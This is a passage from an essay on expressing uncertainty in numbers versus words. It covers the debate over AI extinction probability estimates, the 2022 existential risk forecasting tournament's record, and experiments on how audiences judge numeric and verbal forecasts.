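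His main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up. Physicists had published papers showing that it could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes put the chance that the safety argument was mistaken at no less than one in 1,000. He gave the same minimum for the chance that the collider would destroy the world if the argument was mistaken. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, or an average of 6,700 deaths in a world of 6.7 billion people.

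Yudkowsky accepted that the physicists might be wrong, but thought the figures made a weak argument seem authoritative. The figures also made it seem that another safety paper could lower the risk, even though the speaker could have raised the same objection to any paper. A number that no evidence could change does not summarise evidence. Yudkowsky would rather have debated a general rule, such as whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety nobody can prove beyond doubt.

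He admits his views don't fit together. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. Yet he doubts he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He prefers to live with the contradiction until he finds a way to become more accurate, rather than adjust one of the numbers to remove it.

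Catching a ball is a poor comparison for judging the collider's risk, though, because fielders have caught thousands of balls and found out at once whether they succeeded. Nobody has had any practice with machines that might end the world, so intuition about them is no more trustworthy than an invented number. Readers of the essay also objected that most reasoning about people and institutions doesn't start from figures, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid numbers almost everywhere. One reader recommended making up a number and revising it as soon as it clashed with others, and saw the main danger as anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number. Yudkowsky grants that numbers can expose errors, such as rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts.

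### The dispute over AI risk

A prominent recent argument about invented numbers concerns the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They don't object to people making the estimates, and they think companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. But they say a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability alone doesn't do that.

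Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of similar events, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

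Their evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in 2022 to estimate the likelihood of various dangers and try to persuade one another. After months of argument, few had changed their minds. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
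|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% risk of extinction can decide a policy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk means 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't show whose estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that people would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

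These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score. A calibration check can need even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, she should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none will. If none does, her 1% is probably too high. People can therefore detect exaggerated fears of plane crashes or bank failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still holds after this correction, because accuracy about bank failures is little evidence of accuracy about extinction.

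Several people replied that governments can't avoid the question of how large the risk from AI is by refusing to state a number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader thought that policies should also help if the risk is high.

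In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), then a product manager at Metaculus, points out that "negligible" is itself a vague forecast. She argues that numbers let people say what would change their minds. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. This looks like a slip of Hickman's, since she describes the thousandfold increase as tenfold, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said "negligible" and "more worried".

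Hickman also cites the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when commentators published conflicting predictions. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a European war, one of Keynes's examples, and readers could follow the forecasters' changing judgement through the numbers. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where there are many comparable past events, so the example does little to justify estimates of extinction.

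Policymakers also need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, they can estimate the danger if nobody acts and compare it with the danger if someone tries to deflect the asteroid. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of their normal business. A single probability of disaster combines the danger with the expected effect of everyone's efforts to prevent it.

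*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on how effective altruists reason, compares forecasters in this position to a newcomer at a poker table who has never heard of cards. She should ask what the rules are before assigning probabilities to her opponents' hands. The essay argues that people's good short-range records justify trusting their long-range forecasts only if there is reason to think the same forces drive near and distant events.

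### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters did so more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

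| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

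The four results favour the AI experts over the superforecasters. They would do so by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is much weaker than that. It still counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'.

The forecasters had been too cautious about some technologies, but both groups expected too much progress on climate. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the short-range questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change or one that extended current trends.

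The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. But it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and how worried they were about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, although 38 questions, several closely related, are not many to judge by.

The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that matches people in most intellectual work. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

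## The social costs of speaking in percentages

A forecaster with good grounds for a number may still hesitate to say it. "There's a 70% chance I'll come to your party" is clearer than "I'll probably come", but many hosts would find it strange. People complain that percentages sound pedantic, sound arrogant, expose the speaker to blame, and take more effort than most conversations justify. Evidence about one complaint is often irrelevant to the others.

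### Pedantry, arrogance, blame and effort

The complaint that percentages are pedantic is about style. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) describes an argument between Kent and one of his chief deputies at the CIA, R. Jack Smith. Smith disliked seeing "2-to-1" and "50-50" in the office's papers, and told Kent he was turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

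Kent's "poets", the colleagues who resisted his lexicon, had some good arguments for phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which hint at odds without stating them. Suppose an analyst wants to mention what Khrushchev might have had in the back of his mind. Everyone knows she lacks the evidence for "probably", so using it would make her "look silly", as Kent puts their case, while "may well" lets her raise the idea. The poets could also argue that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise writer's meaning however hard she works. Kent accepted this and deplored it. Later experiments on official lexicons support the argument that readers will miss the meaning of precise words, but not of numbers printed in the sentence.

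People who state forecasts as percentages can seem arrogant because they appear to claim more knowledge than they have. *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (MichaelA, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Jason Schukraft, who was studying whether invertebrates are conscious for the research group Rethink Priorities. Schukraft says that when he reads, for example, that Latin America has a 16% chance of dominating the market for plant-based seafood by 2025, he suspects that the author doesn't appreciate how complicated the subject is. He expected scientists to react the same way if his group published probabilities that various animals are conscious, and feared that they would then be less willing to work with it.

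Publishing an estimate of 16% can lose a forecaster a collaborator even when the number is reasonable. Researchers can still record estimates privately, and Schukraft himself recommends that they do so regularly to see how their views change. MichaelA adds that leaving numbers out can also hurt a forecaster's reputation, because people from the hard sciences may find an argument without them "hand-wavey".

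Schukraft also worried that any figures he published would "steal the show", and that readers would repeat the percentage and forget the qualifications. Kent's office had faced the same problem when it had to draw up tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the written warnings, the office printed a notice across them in red, forbidding anyone to use them without the full text.

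Fear of blame gives forecasters a less respectable reason to avoid numbers. In a passage called "The Lurking Weasel", Kent accuses his own profession of looking for expressions that sound definite but free the writer from responsibility. An analyst who writes that something "appears" to be true doesn't say to whom it appears so. One who writes "reportedly" doesn't say how reliable the report was, although she handles dozens a day and knows that some are almost certainly true and others almost certainly nonsense.

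It is plausible that experts choose words over numbers to avoid blame, but there is little experimental support for this. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, point to Ido Erev and Brent Cohen's study of basketball forecasts. If experts were avoiding blame, they should use words more often when other people's money depends on their forecasts, but the basketball experts did not. However, there were only four of them, and a sports journalist has less to fear from a wrong forecast than an intelligence analyst does.

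The complaint about effort is the easiest to accept. MichaelA imagines spending a few hours on a detailed model to decide which headphones to buy, when he could read a few reviews and go with his gut. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, spends hundreds of hours a year on its models, but tens of millions of dollars depend on them and it can reuse them every year.

Stating a probability takes seconds, but in conversation, defining the event is often harder. If someone asks a friend whether a new film will be good, the answer "80%" has no clear meaning until they agree on what counts as good, and few people would enjoy that discussion.

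### Giving words and receiving numbers

Wallsten and Budescu report a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express their own uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to get numbers from other people. Psychologists call this the preference paradox. Students who chose words said words were easier, more natural and more personal, while those who chose numbers said numbers were more precise. Many who preferred words would still use numbers if they had solid evidence or the occasion was important enough.

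People who use vague words themselves but want figures from others are less hypocritical than they sound. Vague words suit a speaker who has only a rough opinion, but a figure makes it easier for her listener to tell what she thinks.

The paradox also applies to fewer people than the two majorities suggest. Only 35% of the students wanted to give words but receive numbers, and almost nobody wanted the reverse. If everyone chose either words or numbers, nearly all of the other 65% wanted to give and receive the same form.

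| | Prefers to receive words | Prefers to receive numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to give words | 30% | 35% |
| Prefers to give numbers | about 0% | 35% |

About two-thirds of the students therefore wanted the same format in both roles. (Juanchich and Sirota give the share who preferred to give words as 45%, not 65%. That is probably a slip, because 20% of the students would then have wanted to give numbers and receive words.)

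Juanchich and Sirota doubt that people generally prefer words to numbers. Doctors, journalists and police profilers often use words like "possible", but that doesn't mean they prefer them. Many experiments also made people choose between a vague word and an exact percentage, so those who chose the word may just have wanted to be vague. When another team offered a choice between a word and a range such as "30%–40%", most people chose the range.

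In their own experiments, Juanchich and Sirota let people answer however they liked. They asked about obscure facts, such as whether the Luster is a Norwegian fish, and about other people's choices, such as whether someone would give blood if a neighbour asked. They also asked about games of chance, such as drawing a heart from a pack of cards. In the third experiment, a pie chart showed the exact probability of each outcome. The table gives the share of answers that contained only words.

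| Question about | Spoken answers (55 people) | Written answers (201 people) | Written answers with pie charts (220 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar fact | 83% | 70% | 42% |
| Someone's choice | 75% | 66% | 41% |
| A game of chance | 36% | 30% | 41% |

People mostly used numbers when they had one available. The pie charts removed nearly all the difference between topics, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for words is a reluctance to make up a figure. The researchers counted an answer as numerical even if its only number was the number of possible outcomes, so the low figures for purely verbal answers about cards and dice don't mean that everyone else stated a probability.

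Not all listeners want numbers. In one study of medical patients, 35% wanted to hear about risks in words, 32% wanted numbers, 22% had no preference and 8% wanted both. A doctor can ask which a patient prefers rather than assume it's a percentage.

### Whether audiences punish uncertainty

A speaker might fear that saying "70%" will make her look less competent than a rival who sounds certain, even if she accepts that listeners want numbers. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

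Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* summarizes research in which people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But people did not rate advisers lower for giving a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or for saying that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

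An adviser can appear competent without hiding her uncertainty if she states it as the probability of an event. She can say "70%" firmly, whereas "I'm not sure" describes her own state of mind and may make her seem unprepared. A number may also serve her better than "probably", which many people would choose as the modest option.

In a 2023 paper, Gaertig and Simmons went on to measure whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted outcomes such as the total points in an American football game. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast, and earned more if the one they submitted was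 accurate.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range can show people that their own guess is unreasonable. Someone who has predicted 70 points can see from the range that this is unlikely according to the model, whereas from "45" alone she can't tell how far off she might be. This advantage is specific to forecasts of quantities, because a forecast that a team has a 70% chance of winning gives the listener no such range to check her guess against.

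News organisations have similar worries about admitting uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third said there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings across all three topics.

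| What readers saw | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain, as it should, without clearly reducing trust. The verbal warning reduced trust in both the figure and its authors. One likely reason is that it gave no size for the uncertainty, so readers could imagine the worst. But in a second experiment, verbal warnings still reduced trust in the figure more than ranges did, even though some described it as possibly only "slightly" higher or lower.

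Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments and found that ranges reduced trust in the figures a little, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for verbal warnings. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

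These experiments dealt with estimates of present facts, not forecasts, and every version included a number. They show that a precise admission of uncertainty does less harm than a vague one, but not quite that "70%" does less harm than "probably". Together with Gaertig and Simmons's results, they are a good answer to forecasters who fear losing their audience's respect if they state a probability. They are a weaker answer to the charge of pedantry, because the participants were reading the news or had a forecast to make, rather than talking casually with a friend.

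### Credibility after an unlikely event

A forecaster's credibility is harder to keep when something she called unlikely happens. If she uses "unlikely" to mean 20%, such events should happen one time in five, but listeners tend to treat each one as a mistake. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, compared forecasts in words, in numbers and in a mixture of both. Communicators lost the least credibility when they had used numbers, whether a single figure or a range. In the team's earlier *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the format made no difference to credibility before people knew the outcome.

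Jenkins and colleagues studied only forecasts that seemed to fail. Numbers gave the most protection in those cases, which seems encouraging for analysts who avoid numbers because they fear blame. Collins and Mandel added forecasts that seemed to succeed. They asked people to imagine that a financial adviser had told them a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in a second, larger experiment). In the story, participants followed the forecast and did not invest. Some then learned that the share had risen and others that it had fallen.

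People thought better of the adviser who had given a number when the share price rose, but preferred the one who had said "unlikely" when it fell. With forecasts of "likely" or about 70%, the format made no difference in either case. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds more like advice not to buy than "a 20% chance" does, so the adviser gets more credit if the price falls and more blame if it rises. People's ratings of the adviser's accuracy depended much more on whether this implied advice had proved right than on the probability itself.

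The results can be combined to estimate which format would serve a well-calibrated adviser better over many forecasts. In the first experiment, "unlikely" cost the adviser about 0.96 standard deviations of credibility, compared with the number, when the share rose, and gained 0.80 when it fell. In the second, the figures were 0.80 and 0.46. If shares with a 20% chance rise one time in five, and those with a 25% chance one time in four, the average advantage of "unlikely" is

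first experiment: 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.45

second experiment: 0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.15

An adviser whose clients judged her equally on every forecast would therefore do somewhat better using the word than the number. The calculation is rough, because each participant judged a single imaginary forecast rather than a record built up over time. It also gives misses and successes equal weight, whereas an official who fails to warn of a flood may be remembered only for that. For rare disasters, the number is the safer choice even for someone who cares only about her reputation.

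### What vagueness is good for

Some of the effects that make words poor at conveying probability also make them useful in other ways. A manager who says "I may have to let you go" is breaking bad news gently. Juanchich and Sirota point out that "there is a 25% chance that I have to let you go" would sound unnatural. It would also give the employee a figure to dwell on. But this kind of tact works best when the listener doesn't have to act on the answer, and an employee with a mortgage might well want to know whether "may" means 25% or 90%.

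Vagueness can also be an honest way to say that the speaker has no estimate. Kent disliked loose language, but he reserved the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds his analysts could not judge. He hoped it would prompt readers to make contingency plans. It could do so only if analysts used it sparingly and never wrote "just possible" or "a distinct possibility", which imply odds.

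Vague forecasts can also help a group by leading its members to act differently from one another. Suppose three people bet on a spinner divided into areas of 50%, 30% and 20%. If they know these figures, all three will sensibly bet on the largest area, and half the time everyone loses. If a vague description leads each of them to choose a different area, one of them always wins. That is better for a group that needs only one success, such as a country with three laboratories looking for the same vaccine.

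In 1991, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and Margaret Neal tested whether advisers would use vague words when they stood to gain from it. An adviser described a three-part spinner to three people who had to bet on it and to two observers. The bettors always earned most by being right. The adviser and the observers earned money only if all three bettors won in one condition, and if at least one won in the other. According to Juanchich and Sirota, advisers used vague words more often when a single winner was enough, although they mostly used numbers overall.

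The vagueness helped the adviser and the observers but hurt the bettors. In the example above, each bettor's chance of winning is 50% when they all know the odds, but averages 33% when they spread out. A government that wanted laboratories to try different approaches could tell them the odds and pay some of them to pursue the less promising ones. A vague forecast would save that money, but it works by leaving some people with a worse idea of their chances.

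### One question and three answers

Suppose that in early December Leah asks her builder whether her new kitchen will be ready for Christmas lunch. She can book a room in a pub now for £100, which she won't get back. If she doesn't book and the kitchen isn't ready, a caterer will cost her £400. If the chance of a delay is p, not booking costs her £400 × p on average, so she should book if p is more than 25%.

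The builder might say, "It'll probably be ready." In David Wark's survey, most intelligence analysts took "probably" to mean a chance between 65% and 85%. That leaves a 15% to 35% chance of a delay, so not booking could cost Leah from £60 to £140 on average, and she still doesn't know whether to book. The same answer would have been ideal for a neighbour who was only asking to be friendly.

He might instead say, "There's an 81.5% chance." Leah can use this to work out that not booking would cost her £74 on average. But she may wonder where the half a percent came from, and no builder has fitted enough kitchens to tell 81.5% from 80%. Rounding to 80% would have changed the average cost by only £6 and his expected Brier score by about 0.0002. He also hasn't told her what the figure depends on.

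A better answer would be: "I'd guess about 80%. It mostly depends on the worktop. If that comes on Friday I'd say 95%, and if it doesn't, more like 35%." The words "I'd guess about" make the number sound less exact, and the reason he gives shows what it is based on. His figures are also consistent if he thinks the worktop has a 75% chance of arriving on Friday, because 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%.

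Leah can now see that she should wait, provided the pub will still have a room on Friday. If the worktop arrives, she won't book, and her average cost will be £20. If it doesn't, she will book for £100. Waiting therefore costs her

0.75 × £20 + 0.25 × £100 = £40

on average, compared with £80 if she never books and £100 if she books today. The builder's two extra sentences save her £40.

Rounding to the nearest 10% suits most conversations, but not when the chance is close to 0% or 100%. If the builder thinks there is a 2% chance that he has damaged a gas pipe, he should tell Leah the chance is "about one in fifty", and she will not think him pedantic.
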